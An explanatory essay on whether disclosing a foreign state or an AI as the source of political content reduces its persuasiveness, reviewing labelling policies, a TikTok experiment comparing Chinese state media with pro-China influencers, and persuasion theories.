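# Does Disclosing a Foreign State or an AI as the Source Make Political Content Less Persuasive?

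## Sources, labels and the measurement of persuasion

Source disclosure means telling an audience who made, paid for or controls a message. In political communication it usually takes the form of a label, a short notice on a post, video, account or advert, such as "state-controlled media" beside a broadcaster's name or "AI-generated" under a picture. Several governments now require some labels by law, and the large social media platforms have added their own. The official reason is usually transparency. The US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* give "informed evaluation" as the purpose of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), which makes people who do political work for foreign governments register and label their material. Whether a label also makes the material less persuasive is a separate question that only evidence about audiences can settle. That question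 became more pressing in January 2026, when *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) reported an experiment in which Chinese state media on TikTok lowered Americans' opinion of China, while pro-China influencers raised it.

### What a label can disclose

In an invented example, an account named Harbour Voice posts about an invented country: "The port deal with Norland will bring 4,000 jobs to our coast. What are its critics offering instead?" Depending on the facts, any of four labels could accurately appear beneath the post.

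| Fact disclosed | How the label would read | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state controls the outlet | "Norland state-controlled media" | Whether a person or an AI wrote the post |
| A government paid the speaker | "Distributed by Harbour Voice on behalf of the Government of Norland" | Whether the speaker believes it, and who or what wrote it |
| An AI produced the words | "AI-generated" | Who ordered the post, paid for it and published it |
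| A named operator is behind the AI | "Written by an AI system that Norland's Ministry of Trade operates" | How far a person checked or edited the text |

Erlich (2023), in *TikTok's state-affiliated media policy*, defines state-controlled media by "clear editorial control and decision-making by members of the state". TikTok's staff review an outlet's leadership, safeguards and published content. They look more closely at outlets that depend on state money, but the test is control. YouTube discloses funding instead. According to YouTube's *Information panel providing publisher context*, the notice under a video explains how the publisher is funded and is not a comment on a government's editorial influence. Early versions used the words "funded in whole or in part" and appeared on both state outlets, such as Russia's RT, and publicly funded broadcasters. Many of the outlets objected, according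 to CPJ's *YouTube labels on public broadcasters draw ire in US, Russia*.

The wording of the payment label in the table comes from FARA, which requires a statement naming both the distributor and the "foreign principal", meaning the government, party or other foreign body behind the material. FARA also covers someone who acts at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, even without payment.

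"AI-generated" is a different kind of fact. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label such content, separates labels about process from labels about harm, and notes that users are often confused about what AI labels mean. In research that *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews, people correctly linked "AI generated" with content made by AI, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. So a reader who sees "AI-generated" under the port post learns only how it was written. Norland's trade ministry, a shipping company or a student with a free chatbot could have published it under the same label. Naming the software still doesn't identify the operator, the person, company or state that runs the system. The label that Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) put under a news article in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy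 of online content*, "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence", names a product that anyone can use.

A foreign state can also campaign without using AI. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found that 147 of them (27%) involved AI tools, up from 41 the year before. Even if every use of AI had been labelled, nearly three quarters of the 2025 incidents would have carried no label.

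### From overt to covert

A label can add more information when the source is less obvious to the audience. State broadcasters such as RT and China's CGTN are among the most overt sources, because their ownership is public knowledge. Co-opted local outlets, which are newspapers or websites in the target country that carry a foreign government's material under their own familiar names, are less overt. EEAS describes a similar practice, in which operators passed CGTN content through intermediary sites to hide its origin.

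Paid influencers are even harder to recognise. FARA.us' *Two Employees of Russian State-Controlled Media Outlet Indicted* describes a case in which US prosecutors allege that RT secretly financed a content company in Tennessee and funnelled nearly $10 million to online commentators. Nearly 2,000 videos followed, with more than 16 million views on YouTube alone, and viewers were not told that RT was paying. Semafor's *Is YouTube Beijing's new soft power* describes an arrangement without a salary, in which the state-run All-China Youth Federation offers Americans with at least 300,000 followers an all-expenses-paid ten-day tour of Chinese cities. A guest's enthusiasm may be sincere, so a label reading "paid by China" would be only partly accurate.

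The unpaid sympathiser, who praises a government out of conviction, comes next to the paid influencer on the range. ("Pro-government influencer" covers both.) The sympathiser hides nothing but is placed near the covert end because the range orders speakers by how hard it is for a viewer to tell whether a government is involved, and a sympathiser and a secret employee can look identical from the outside. No truthful payment label exists for the sympathiser, because there is no payment to disclose. The fake account, which a campaign's staff or software runs under an invented identity, is at the far end. The campaign will not label it, so disclosure has to come from a platform or an investigator.

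EEAS (2024) uses a coarser scale with four levels. Official state channels and state-controlled outlets are overt, state-linked channels conceal their connection, and state-aligned channels are those for which investigators cannot show a direct link. Among about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in 2025, the shares were 2.5%, 7%, 4.5% and 86% respectively. These shares do not measure influence, because they count channels rather than viewers and one broadcaster can reach more people than a thousand bot accounts. About 88% of the material came from X, partly because X's data are easier to obtain.

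In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era*, Goldstein and DiResta classify propaganda channels as overt or covert and as broadcast or social, and argue that governments now combine them. They describe two combinations in an interview, the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*. In one, fake accounts boost posts from overt state media to make a position look more popular than it is. In the other, state media quote "journalists" invented by the state's own staff. Ordinary users who share this material unknowingly help spread the propaganda.

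### How experiments measure persuasion

People who choose to watch RT differ from people who do not, so simply comparing their opinions reveals little about RT's effect. A randomised survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group something different and ask everyone the same questions. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they saw. The control group sees no message, or an irrelevant one, and its answers show what participants would have thought without the message being tested.

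The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on propaganda articles. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with an article's thesis, compared with 47% of those who read propaganda by human writers. Subtracting one from the other gives a persuasive effect of 23 percentage points, though in relative terms agreement nearly doubled. Some studies instead ask each person to mark their support on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading, and report the average change in points. A ten-point shift on such a scale may mean that most people moved a little; it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

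Every estimate carries some error, because participants are assigned to groups by chance. Researchers express this error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with the other values in the interval, and they fit values near the middle better than those near the ends. A result of "no significant effect" therefore doesn't show that there was no effect.

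### The disclosure effect

The disclosure effect is the persuasive effect of a message with its source named, minus the effect of the same message with no source named. Writing *Y* for average support in each group,

disclosure effect = (*Y* labelled − *Y* control) − (*Y* unlabelled − *Y* control) = *Y* labelled − *Y* unlabelled.

The control group cancels out when the labeled and unlabeled messages are compared. But without either a control group or a measure of opinion beforehand, researchers cannot tell whether the message persuaded anyone.

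Suppose researchers divide 3,000 people into three groups of 1,000. The control group reads nothing about the port, and 40% support the deal. A second group reads the Harbour Voice post without a label, and 48% support the deal. A third reads the same post under the label "Norland state-controlled media", and 45% do. The post raises support by 8 points without the label and by 5 points with it, so the disclosure effect is −3 points, which is three eighths of the unlabelled post's effect.

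The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points for the unlabelled post and from about 1 to 9 for the labelled post, so both versions persuaded. The interval for the disclosure effect runs from roughly −7 to +1. Because it includes zero, the experiment has not shown that the label matters, although it may well matter. With the same percentages, each group would have needed some 2,200 people for the interval to exclude zero. Disclosure effects are differences between effects that are often small themselves, and many studies are too small to detect them.

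A negative disclosure effect is also different from backlash, in which opinion moves against the message. In a backlash, the labelled group would end below the control group. If it ended at 37%, for example, the post's effect would be −3 points and the disclosure effect −11.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four little-debated policies. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author. For each policy, the wording was the same in all three groups. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could still have reduced the message's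 effect slightly, by less than a fifth, but the interval rules out a large reduction for messages of this type.

The measured effect of a label depends on the baseline. Gallegos and colleagues argue that the group without a label is the right baseline for judging a labelling policy, since human writing would carry no label under most proposals. But in that group, 39% of people thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A label adds little information for people who have already guessed the source correctly.

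### Four outcomes that studies often confuse

A researcher could ask people who read the post about the port whether they trust Harbour Voice, believe the figure of 4,000 jobs, would share the post, and support the deal. These questions measure, in order, trust in the source, belief that a claim is accurate, willingness to share, and opinion on the issue. Only the last measures support for what the post argued for. A reader might distrust Norland, suspect that the jobs figure is inflated, and decline to share the post, yet still support the port more than before because the post made them think about jobs for the first time.

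Noels and colleagues count changes in belief, attitude and intended behaviour as persuasion, and treat trust in the source and ratings of a message's quality as proxies. Their survey reports as a common finding that AI labels lower persuasiveness, but much of the evidence it cites consists of proxies, such as how competent the source seemed, which argument readers preferred or how good an advert was. In one of the studies, by Böhm and colleagues, readers who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its author as less competent but were just as willing to follow it.

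Wang and colleagues measured both perceived accuracy and policy support in a single experiment. They asked 3,861 British adults to read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page, and put the ChatGPT notice at the end for half of them. The notice clearly lowered the article's perceived accuracy, by 0.163 on a five-point scale. Support for the policy fell by only 0.022, and a difference at least that large would occur about 62% of the time if the notice had no effect. The confidence interval for the change in support is roughly −0.11 to +0.06, so a fall as large as the one in accuracy is unlikely. But everyone read an article and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the experiment did not measure how much the article itself changed people's views. If it changed few minds, the notice had little persuasion to reduce.

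Trust can fall without a change in opinion for several reasons. Readers can weigh an argument without relying on whoever makes it, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the factual, evidence-heavy style of AI-written messages makes their persuasiveness especially resistant to information about their author. As Wang and colleagues point out, opinions on policy also rest on older loyalties and values, whereas readers rating an article have no earlier opinion of it, so their ratings change easily. A loss of credibility may also have only a partial effect on opinion. If each one-point drop in rated accuracy lowered support by a fifth of a point, the drop that Wang and colleagues found would lower support by about 0.03 points, too little for their study to detect.

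Willingness to share also matters because a label that discourages sharing reduces the number of readers, even if it changes no reader's opinion. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which engagement fell for content with an AI label. The disclosure effect does not include the loss of readers from reduced sharing because it compares only people who have seen the message.

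## The TikTok experiment that contrasted state media with influencers

Incerti and colleagues tested whether pro-China videos on TikTok change American opinion, and whether it matters who posts them. They did not design the experiment to measure the effect of disclosure, but it is relevant to the argument about labels because, of the two kinds of video, only the kind that lowered opinion of China carried a state media label. How much of the difference the label could explain depends on which videos people saw and how the researchers chose them.

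### Who posts about China, and how many people watch

In February 2025 the researchers searched TikTok for "#China" from ten new accounts in large US cities, so that viewing history would not affect the results. They then followed links from the creators they found to other creators, and collected about 40,000 videos from some 23,000 accounts. If at least 15% of an account's recent videos mentioned China, they examined it by hand. They classed an account as a "foreign influencer" if at least three of its ten latest videos were about China, it portrayed Chinese politics, economics or culture favourably, and it was not a known state outlet. Of the 204 accounts that met these criteria, more than half covered culture, including travel, food and humour, while 42% covered the economy and 23% politics.

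The researchers compared 3,321 videos from these influencers with 316 from 24 official state media accounts. About 10% of the influencers' videos had reached 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of the state media videos, and the influencers' videos also got more likes, shares and comments. Videos from both groups are rare in a typical TikTok feed compared with non-political content.

Influencers did not need ties to the Chinese government to be selected. In a 2025 conference abstract, Incerti and colleagues wrote that some of these influencers have direct financial or other ties to the government, while others have none but make content that suits it. The researchers could not tell which were which because they could not observe payments from a state or a sponsor. They could estimate that, if TikTok pays $0.50 to $1 per thousand views, the median influencer who qualified for payment earned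 $400 to $800 a month from views, and the most popular one earned $62,000 to $125,000. Some creators can therefore make a good living from praising China without any government's money.

### Four minutes in a copy of the app

The researchers used the survey company Cint to recruit about 8,600 Americans, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants used a working copy of TikTok that the team had built to control what appeared in each feed. One group received videos from Chinese state media and another received videos from pro-China influencers. The control group saw nature clips or popular entertainment. Everyone spent four minutes in the app and then answered a survey.

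A fifth of the participants had to watch every video that appeared (the forced arm). The rest could skip any video (the free-choice arm), and their feeds mixed the China videos with nature and entertainment. The forced arm measures the China videos' effect on people who see them. The free-choice arm is closer to ordinary use, but some people scroll past the China videos, which dilutes the measured effect. To make up for that, the researchers assigned most of the sample to this arm after a pilot with 500 participants.

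The researchers sampled real videos, with popular ones more likely to be chosen, and discarded any that were not in English, were not about China or contained inappropriate material. That left 67 influencer videos and 89 state media videos. Within each set, political, economic and cultural videos had an equal chance of appearing.

The state media videos came from six accounts: three from CGTN, one each from Phoenix TV Hong Kong and the Chinese embassy in the United States, and a personal account that is apparently Li Jingjing's. VOA identifies Li as a CGTN reporter, but Li is also among the "influencers" in a 2022 Associated Press investigation, published in The Independent as *How China's TikTok, Facebook influencers push propaganda*. The investigation found that Facebook and Instagram often labelled such accounts as state-funded, while YouTube and TikTok did not. The two groups of videos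 in the experiment therefore differ in who employs the speaker, and only partly in style.

Before collecting the main data, the researchers registered their predictions that both kinds of video would improve opinion of China and that influencers would improve it more. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), a 19-country experiment by a team that included Incerti and Mattingly, had already found that Chinese state messages persuade, which supported the prediction about state media. The conference abstract had instead predicted that influencers would have weaker effects than state media.

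### Opinion after viewing

The main survey question asked whether participants had a very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable opinion of China. The table gives the difference between each group and its control group. Each of the three indices combines several questions and is reported in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. Participants rated emotions on a five-point scale. "Ns" marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

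| Outcome | Influencers, forced | Influencers, free choice | State media, forced | State media, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards China | +0.17 | +0.21 | −0.09 (ns) | −0.09 |
| View of China's economy | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.07 (ns) | 0.00 (ns) |
| View of its political system | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.10 (ns) | 0.00 (ns) |
| View of its culture | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.05 (ns) | −0.03 (ns) |
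| Feeling upset | +0.05 (ns) | +0.02 (ns) | +0.44 | +0.26 |
| Feeling excited | −0.01 (ns) | −0.06 (ns) | −0.41 | −0.35 |

A rise of 0.21 on a four-point scale is equivalent to about one person in five moving up a step, for example from "somewhat unfavourable" to "somewhat favourable", while nobody else moves. That is a substantial change for a few minutes of short videos. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.27 in the free-choice arm and about 0.07 to 0.27 in the forced arm.

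State media lowered favourability by 0.09 in both arms, but only the free-choice result is significant. Its interval is roughly −0.15 to −0.03, so state media caused a backlash in that arm. The forced estimate is much less precise because only 567 people saw state media in that arm, compared with 2,200 in the free-choice arm. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that state media puts people off only when they can skip it.

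The backlash was also narrow. People who saw state media liked China slightly less, but they did not think less of its economy, political system or culture. In the forced arm, they became more supportive of US cooperation with China on trade and security. That result is fragile, because the researchers tested dozens of outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance, and it is not statistically significant under the stricter corrections for this.

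Influencers had their most consistent effect on views of the economy. Of the statements about China that participants rated, "I admire the Chinese economy" gained the most in both arms. Influencers also improved views of the political system, although the researchers had predicted they would not.

State media left people more upset, less excited and less inspired than the control group, and these differences remain significant even after the strictest correction. The researchers describe the first effect as anger, but they asked about feeling "upset". Some of the drop in excitement and inspiration may reflect the comparison with nature and entertainment clips, which are more exciting and inspiring than most news. However, the influencer groups were compared with the same clips and felt about as excited as the control group. Influencers changed opinions of China without much effect on any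 emotion in the survey, although the researchers had predicted that they would inspire people.

The researchers also estimated that each additional minute of influencer videos raised favourability by about 0.1, and each additional minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. They in effect divided the difference in opinion between the randomly formed groups by the difference in the time those groups spent on China videos. They did not compare heavy viewers with light ones because people who already like China may watch for longer. For influencers, dividing 0.21 by 0.1 implies that free-choice participants spent about two of their four minutes on these videos.

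The per-minute figure does not extend to longer viewing. At 0.1 a minute, four minutes of compulsory influencer videos would have raised favourability by about 0.4. The estimated effect on people forced to watch was 0.17, and the upper end of its interval was well below 0.4. Perhaps most of the effect comes from the first minute, or perhaps people who would rather have skipped the videos are harder to persuade. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but under either one, doubling someone's viewing time would not double the effect.

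To measure behaviour, the researchers invited participants at the end of the survey to sign an Amnesty International petition that commemorated the 1989 killings around Tiananmen and condemned the Chinese government. They counted only people who asked for the petition and then clicked the link. As they had predicted, neither the state media videos nor the influencer videos made a detectable difference. This is a demanding test, since someone can come to admire Chinese trains and still condemn the killings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the videos might affect milder acts, such as buying a Chinese car or supporting a trade deal.

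Participants gave all of these answers within minutes of viewing. The researchers did not contact them again, so nobody knows whether the gain from influencers or the loss from state media lasted until the next day. A drop in favourability that comes with feeling upset might fade with the feeling, and a favourable impression of Shenzhen's skyline might fade just as fast. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effects over months, or people could get used to the videos and stop responding.

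### Why the gap is not a disclosure effect

In the free-choice arm, the gap between state media and influencers was 0.30 points. To find out how much of it comes from disclosure, one would need to show the same videos with and without a label. The experiment covers only two of the four combinations:

| Videos | With a state media label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| From state media | −0.09 | Not tested |
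| From influencers | Not tested | +0.21 |

Moving from one filled cell to the other changes the label, the speaker and the content together. The gap can be split into two parts:

state media labelled − influencers unlabelled = (state media labelled − state media unlabelled) + (state media unlabelled − influencers unlabelled).

Labelled state media videos lowered favourability by 0.09, while unlabelled influencer videos raised it by 0.21. The gap of −0.30 combines the effect of disclosure with the effect of differences in speaker and content. The experiment can't separate the two because it didn't measure the effect of state media videos without a label. If those videos would have raised favourability by 0.21, as the influencers' did, disclosure explains the whole gap. If they would have had no effect, the disclosure effect is −0.09. If they would have lowered favourability by 0.09 anyway,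 the label made no difference. If they would have lowered it by 0.15, the label helped slightly, perhaps because viewers gave the broadcaster credit for being open.

Incerti and colleagues acknowledge that "these are bundled treatments" and say they gave up the ability to separate messenger from message in exchange for realism. They suggest that both may matter, since influencers are not openly aligned with the state and so may be more credible.

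Differences in content probably account for a sizeable part of the gap. One reason to think so is how the researchers chose the accounts. An influencer had to portray China positively to be included, while state media accounts qualified by who ran them, whatever they posted. The two sets of videos had equal shares of politics, economics and culture, but they could still differ in how favorably they portrayed China, because a political video can praise China's government or attack Washington's.

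The state media videos included China's foreign ministry condemning US tariffs and accusing the United States of espionage, the defence ministry criticising the US alliance with Japan, and Chinese troops marching in Moscow on Russia's Victory Day. Such videos could easily lower an American's opinion of China, whoever had posted them. The influencers' videos, most of which could have served as tourism advertising, featured high-speed trains, electric cars, a luxury desert hotel and a travel guide to Chengdu.

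Chinese influencers were about as persuasive as American and European ones, which suggests that Americans don't automatically discount pro-China messages when the speaker has an obvious connection to China. But nationality is a weak signal of government control. A viewer may trust a young woman in Shanghai who praises her city but distrust a ministry spokesman who does the same. The result therefore doesn't show how a state media label would have affected the persuasiveness of the Chinese influencers' videos.

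### The effects of individual videos

The researchers randomly assigned individual videos as well as types of video, so they could also estimate how favourability differed among people who had seen each one. In the free-choice arm, the fifteen most positive estimates are all for influencers' videos and the fifteen most negative are all for state media videos. The highest estimate, +0.38, is for a video of a Chinese influencer explaining why China has no homelessness.

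These estimates might help separate the effect of the label from that of the content if a state media video with harmless content still performed poorly. The most negative estimate, −0.29, is for a video of a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road. Nothing in that description attacks the United States or displays military power, so the label may be why the video did badly.

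The estimate cannot isolate the effect of the monkey video, mainly because participants watched several videos in a session and answered the questions once, at the end. Someone who saw the monkey video probably also saw other state media videos, perhaps including the one about troops in Moscow or the one about the foreign ministry on tariffs. The estimate for the monkey video therefore includes the effects of those other videos. Incerti and colleagues warn about this spillover and say the estimates are useful only for comparing videos within the same group.

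With 89 state media videos, a few will also look extreme by chance, and a list of the most negative will include them. The interval for the monkey video runs from −0.45 to −0.13, and the interval for the fifteenth video on the list, about the launch of a media platform, runs from −0.37 to −0.01. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the list means little. After the strictest correction for multiple tests, only four state media videos remain significant, compared with thirteen influencer videos.

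Even perfect estimates for every video would not isolate the label's effect, because every state media video had a label and no influencer video did. Comparing two state media videos can show whether one kind of content does worse than another, but it can't measure the label's effect because both videos have the label. A state media video and an influencer video differ in speaker and content as well as label. To isolate the label, the researchers would have had to randomly remove it from some showings of the monkey video or add it to some showings of the video about homelessness.

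### What participants knew about the source

The debrief, which participants read after the survey, said that content from Chinese state media had been labelled as such, but it did not describe the label. Erlich explains that TikTok puts its state media label on both an outlet's profile and its content. Fortune (2023) described the label as bold text directly below the account name, which for Russian outlets read "Russia state-controlled media". Fortune also reported on a study of Russian state media accounts, which found that more than a third had no label a year after TikTok announced its labelling policy.

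The label may have added little for viewers who recognised the name of CGTN or the Chinese embassy. Others may have scrolled past without reading the name or the label. The survey plan had no question on whether participants noticed who was behind a video, so the −0.09 is an average over people who knew they were watching Chinese state media and people who did not.

The researchers had predicted that people who were free to skip would watch more of the influencers' videos than of state media's. They watched an average of 28% of each influencer video and 27% of each state media video, compared with 20% for popular entertainment and 34% for nature clips. So a visible label did not drive viewers away in large numbers. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for favourability, since news about Trump may hold attention for reasons that offset any effect of a label. But it suggests that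 influencers reach more people on the real TikTok for reasons other than viewers abandoning state media videos partway through, such as the number of videos influencers post or the way the algorithm distributes them.

All participants also learned before joining that they might be asked to watch content from the Chinese government, and they could decline to take part. The influencers still persuaded them. A general warning that some content may come from a foreign government therefore does not stop unlabelled videos from persuading viewers, at least over a few minutes.

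The experiment can't show whether the warning weakened the influencers' effect, because the control group received it too. The influencers' effect on TikTok users who had no warning could be larger than 0.21. The warning may also have widened the gap between the CGTN and influencer groups, though the experiment has no comparison that could test this. If the warning made participants look out for Chinese government content, a label on a CGTN video would have confirmed their suspicion, while an unlabelled travel video would have seemed to dispel it.

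A warning about "content from the Chinese government" also did not fit the influencers well, since many of them may have had no connection to that government. The debrief was more specific, telling participants that the creators of the China videos might be independent or might "have been paid or otherwise supported by the Chinese government". Participants had already given their opinion of China by then, and the researchers did not ask for it again.

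## Three views of what disclosure does

Incerti and colleagues showed the state media videos only with a label, and theories of persuasion give conflicting predictions about what would have happened without one. One view is that a label weakens a message because people discount what a foreign government tells them. Another is that a good message persuades people regardless of who is named as its source. A third is that a label weakens the post that carries it, but the campaign then moves to channels without labels.

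### Disclosure weakens the message

One of the early experiments on source credibility included a state newspaper. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an experiment in which Yale history students read four short articles on current controversies, each followed by the name of a supposed author or periodical. Some students read that an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read that the same article came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

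When the article carried Oppenheimer's name, the share of readers who moved towards its conclusion was 36 percentage points larger than the share who moved away, while the two shares were equal when it carried Pravda's. Across all four topics, the difference was 23 points for trusted sources and 7 for distrusted ones. Students learned about as much from the sources they distrusted, scoring 82% on a factual quiz compared with 84% for trusted ones. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust interferes with accepting a message but not with learning it.

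Every article carried a name, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. An anonymous article might have persuaded as well as Oppenheimer's or as poorly as Pravda's, and Hovland and Weiss themselves called for a neutral baseline. Later experiments included one. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled many of them in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and found that messages from credible sources persuaded no better than messages with no source named. They presume that readers took the unnamed sources to be credible. If so, the gap arises mostly because the distrusted name reduces persuasion, as the discounting view requires. But most of these readers received their texts from a researcher in a laboratory or classroom, and someone who comes across an anonymous account on TikTok may be warier from the start.

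Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, explain how a name could have this effect. People learn over time how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and they use that knowledge to cope with later attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret the content differently. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant listing that leaves out the hygiene grade. A reader who knows nothing about why businesses omit things may see a glitch, while one who knows more sees an attempt to hide something.

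People can use their persuasion knowledge only when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and a disguised advert is designed to prevent that. According to *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents*, a disclosure can help viewers resist in two ways. It makes them able to resist, because they now know to look for counterarguments. It can also make them want to resist, because people try to restore their freedom to think what they like when they feel that someone is restricting it, a reaction psychologists call reactance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, pooled 61 papers and found that disclosure lowered both credibility and attitudes towards the brand.

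The theory allows for cases where recognising a tactic helps the speaker. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed that when a tactic is credible, thinking about it can make people rate the speaker more favourably. For example, a ministry that publishes an independent audit of its port deal is trying to persuade, but a reader who sees why it chose an audit may think better of the deal.

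*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* argues that labels on covert foreign accounts can also work by exposing deception, because even people with no particular dislike of Russia would think twice about a post if they learned that a Russian agent had posed as a Texan to write it. This argument applies to fake accounts and secretly paid influencers, but not to CGTN, which doesn't pretend to be American. A label on a CGTN video can reveal only who owns the channel. The article concedes that platforms will rarely be certain that a foreign government controls an account, and suggests that they try wording that expresses a probability.

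### How far a careful listener should discount

A small model quantifies these ideas. Suppose a reader of the Harbour Voice post puts the probability that the Norland port deal will bring 4,000 jobs at 0.5. An honest poster looks into the question, gets the right answer with probability 0.8, and reports whatever answer they get. A biased poster says the jobs will come regardless of the facts. Let *b* be the probability the reader assigns to the poster being biased.

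If the jobs are coming, the probability that the reader sees the claim is 0.8(1 − *b*) + *b*. The first term is for honest posters who get it right, and the second is for biased ones. If the jobs are not coming, the probability is 0.2(1 − *b*) + *b*, because honest posters then make the claim only by mistake. The reader's new belief that the jobs are coming follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For a reader who started at 50%, it is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

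When *b* is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.36, and 0.84 ÷ 1.20 = 0.70. When *b* is 0.9, they are 0.98 and 0.92, and 0.98 ÷ 1.90 is about 0.52.

| Reader's estimate that the poster is biased | Belief in the 4,000 jobs after reading |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

A label that raises the reader's suspicion from 20% to 90% therefore has a disclosure effect of about −18 points and removes more than nine tenths of the post's effect. The same label lowers belief only from 53% to 52% in a reader who already thought bias 80% likely. So labels should matter most for accounts that look like ordinary people and least for broadcasters whose ownership is well known.

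In the model, a label makes no difference when a post admits that the jobs won't come. A biased poster never says this, so the post must be from an honest one, and belief that the jobs will come falls to 20% with or without the label. If Norland's own state broadcaster reports that the port will create no jobs, readers have good reason to believe it.

The discounting view makes a firm prediction about distrusted governments, but its prediction about an AI label depends on what readers think of AI. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains that source credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. The label "Norland state-controlled media" mainly informs readers about trustworthiness, and so about *b*. A reader who sees "AI-generated" still doesn't know who wanted the post written, and may instead revise the figure of 0.8 for how often an honest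 source is right. Suppose *b* stays at 0.2. If the reader thinks an AI gets such questions right 60% of the time, belief after reading is 57% instead of 70%. If the reader thinks it gets them right 90% of the time, belief is 77%, and the label has made the post more persuasive.

### Why discounting stops at zero

The reader's belief in the jobs never falls below the initial 50%, however high *b* is. A biased poster makes the claim whether or not it is true, so the claim carries no information and gives the reader no reason to change that belief. Discounting alone can eliminate a message's effect, but it can't produce a backlash.

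A backlash requires a further assumption, such as the reader thinking that the source prefers falsehoods. Suppose a biased poster promises jobs with probability 0.7 when none are coming and 0.3 when they are. A reader who is 90% sure the poster is biased then puts the chance of jobs at 35%, well below the starting point. Few governments lie so reliably, since true claims often serve them just as well, but a reader who regards Norland as an enemy may reason this way.

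Disclosure may also provoke anger and resistance to being persuaded (reactance), which gives people a motive to move away from whatever the speaker wants, even if they learn nothing new about the facts. Prior hostility may have a similar effect. In a field experiment in Taiwan, reading a Beijing-backed news outlet improved attitudes towards China overall but backfired among people who had already been dismissive of China (Kao 2026, *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*).

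Much also depends on what researchers ask. A reader can discount the port post completely and still think worse of Norland for planting it. In the TikTok experiment, the survey asked for people's opinion of China, which was both the subject of the state media videos and the government behind them. Discounting could at most have reduced the videos' effect to zero, so the 0.09-point fall must have come from the content or from a reaction such as anger or hostility.

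### The message persuades whoever is named

In the discounting model, the reader has only the poster's word to go on, but real messages often include reasons. Suppose that Harbour Voice attaches a signed employment contract, and that such a contract is four times as likely to exist if the jobs are coming as if they are not. A reader who can verify the contract should then be at least 80% confident that the jobs are coming, even if Norland's trade ministry wrote the post.

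Psychologists have built this idea into two influential theories, the heuristic-systematic model and the elaboration-likelihood model. In Kumkale and Albarracín's summary, people respond to the strength of the arguments when they have both the ability and the motivation to think about an issue. Otherwise they rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems credible. The theories therefore predict that a label will matter less to someone reading a policy article closely than to someone half-watching a feed. But the person half-watching is also the most likely to miss the label, which is a problem for advocates of labelling.

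Some content barely depends on trust in its source. A viewer who watches a train pull into a gleaming station in Chengdu can see the train, whoever paid for the video, but can't see what the video leaves out. Kao notes that slanted outlets play up favourable stories and play down unfavourable ones, so audiences see a filtered selection. The port deal, for example, might really bring 4,000 jobs while destroying 5,000 in fishing. A reader who checks the figure of 4,000 will find it correct. They won't learn about the lost fishing jobs from a source label, so they would have to imagine those losses to correct for the selection.

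Even people who want to correct for bias tend to do it badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins accurately. Each volunteer received a suggested figure from an adviser who had better information. In some groups the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in one of those groups the volunteers received a note disclosing this. The volunteers with the note discounted the advice too little, and the advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose. As a result, disclosure lowered the volunteers' earnings and raised the advisers' earnings.

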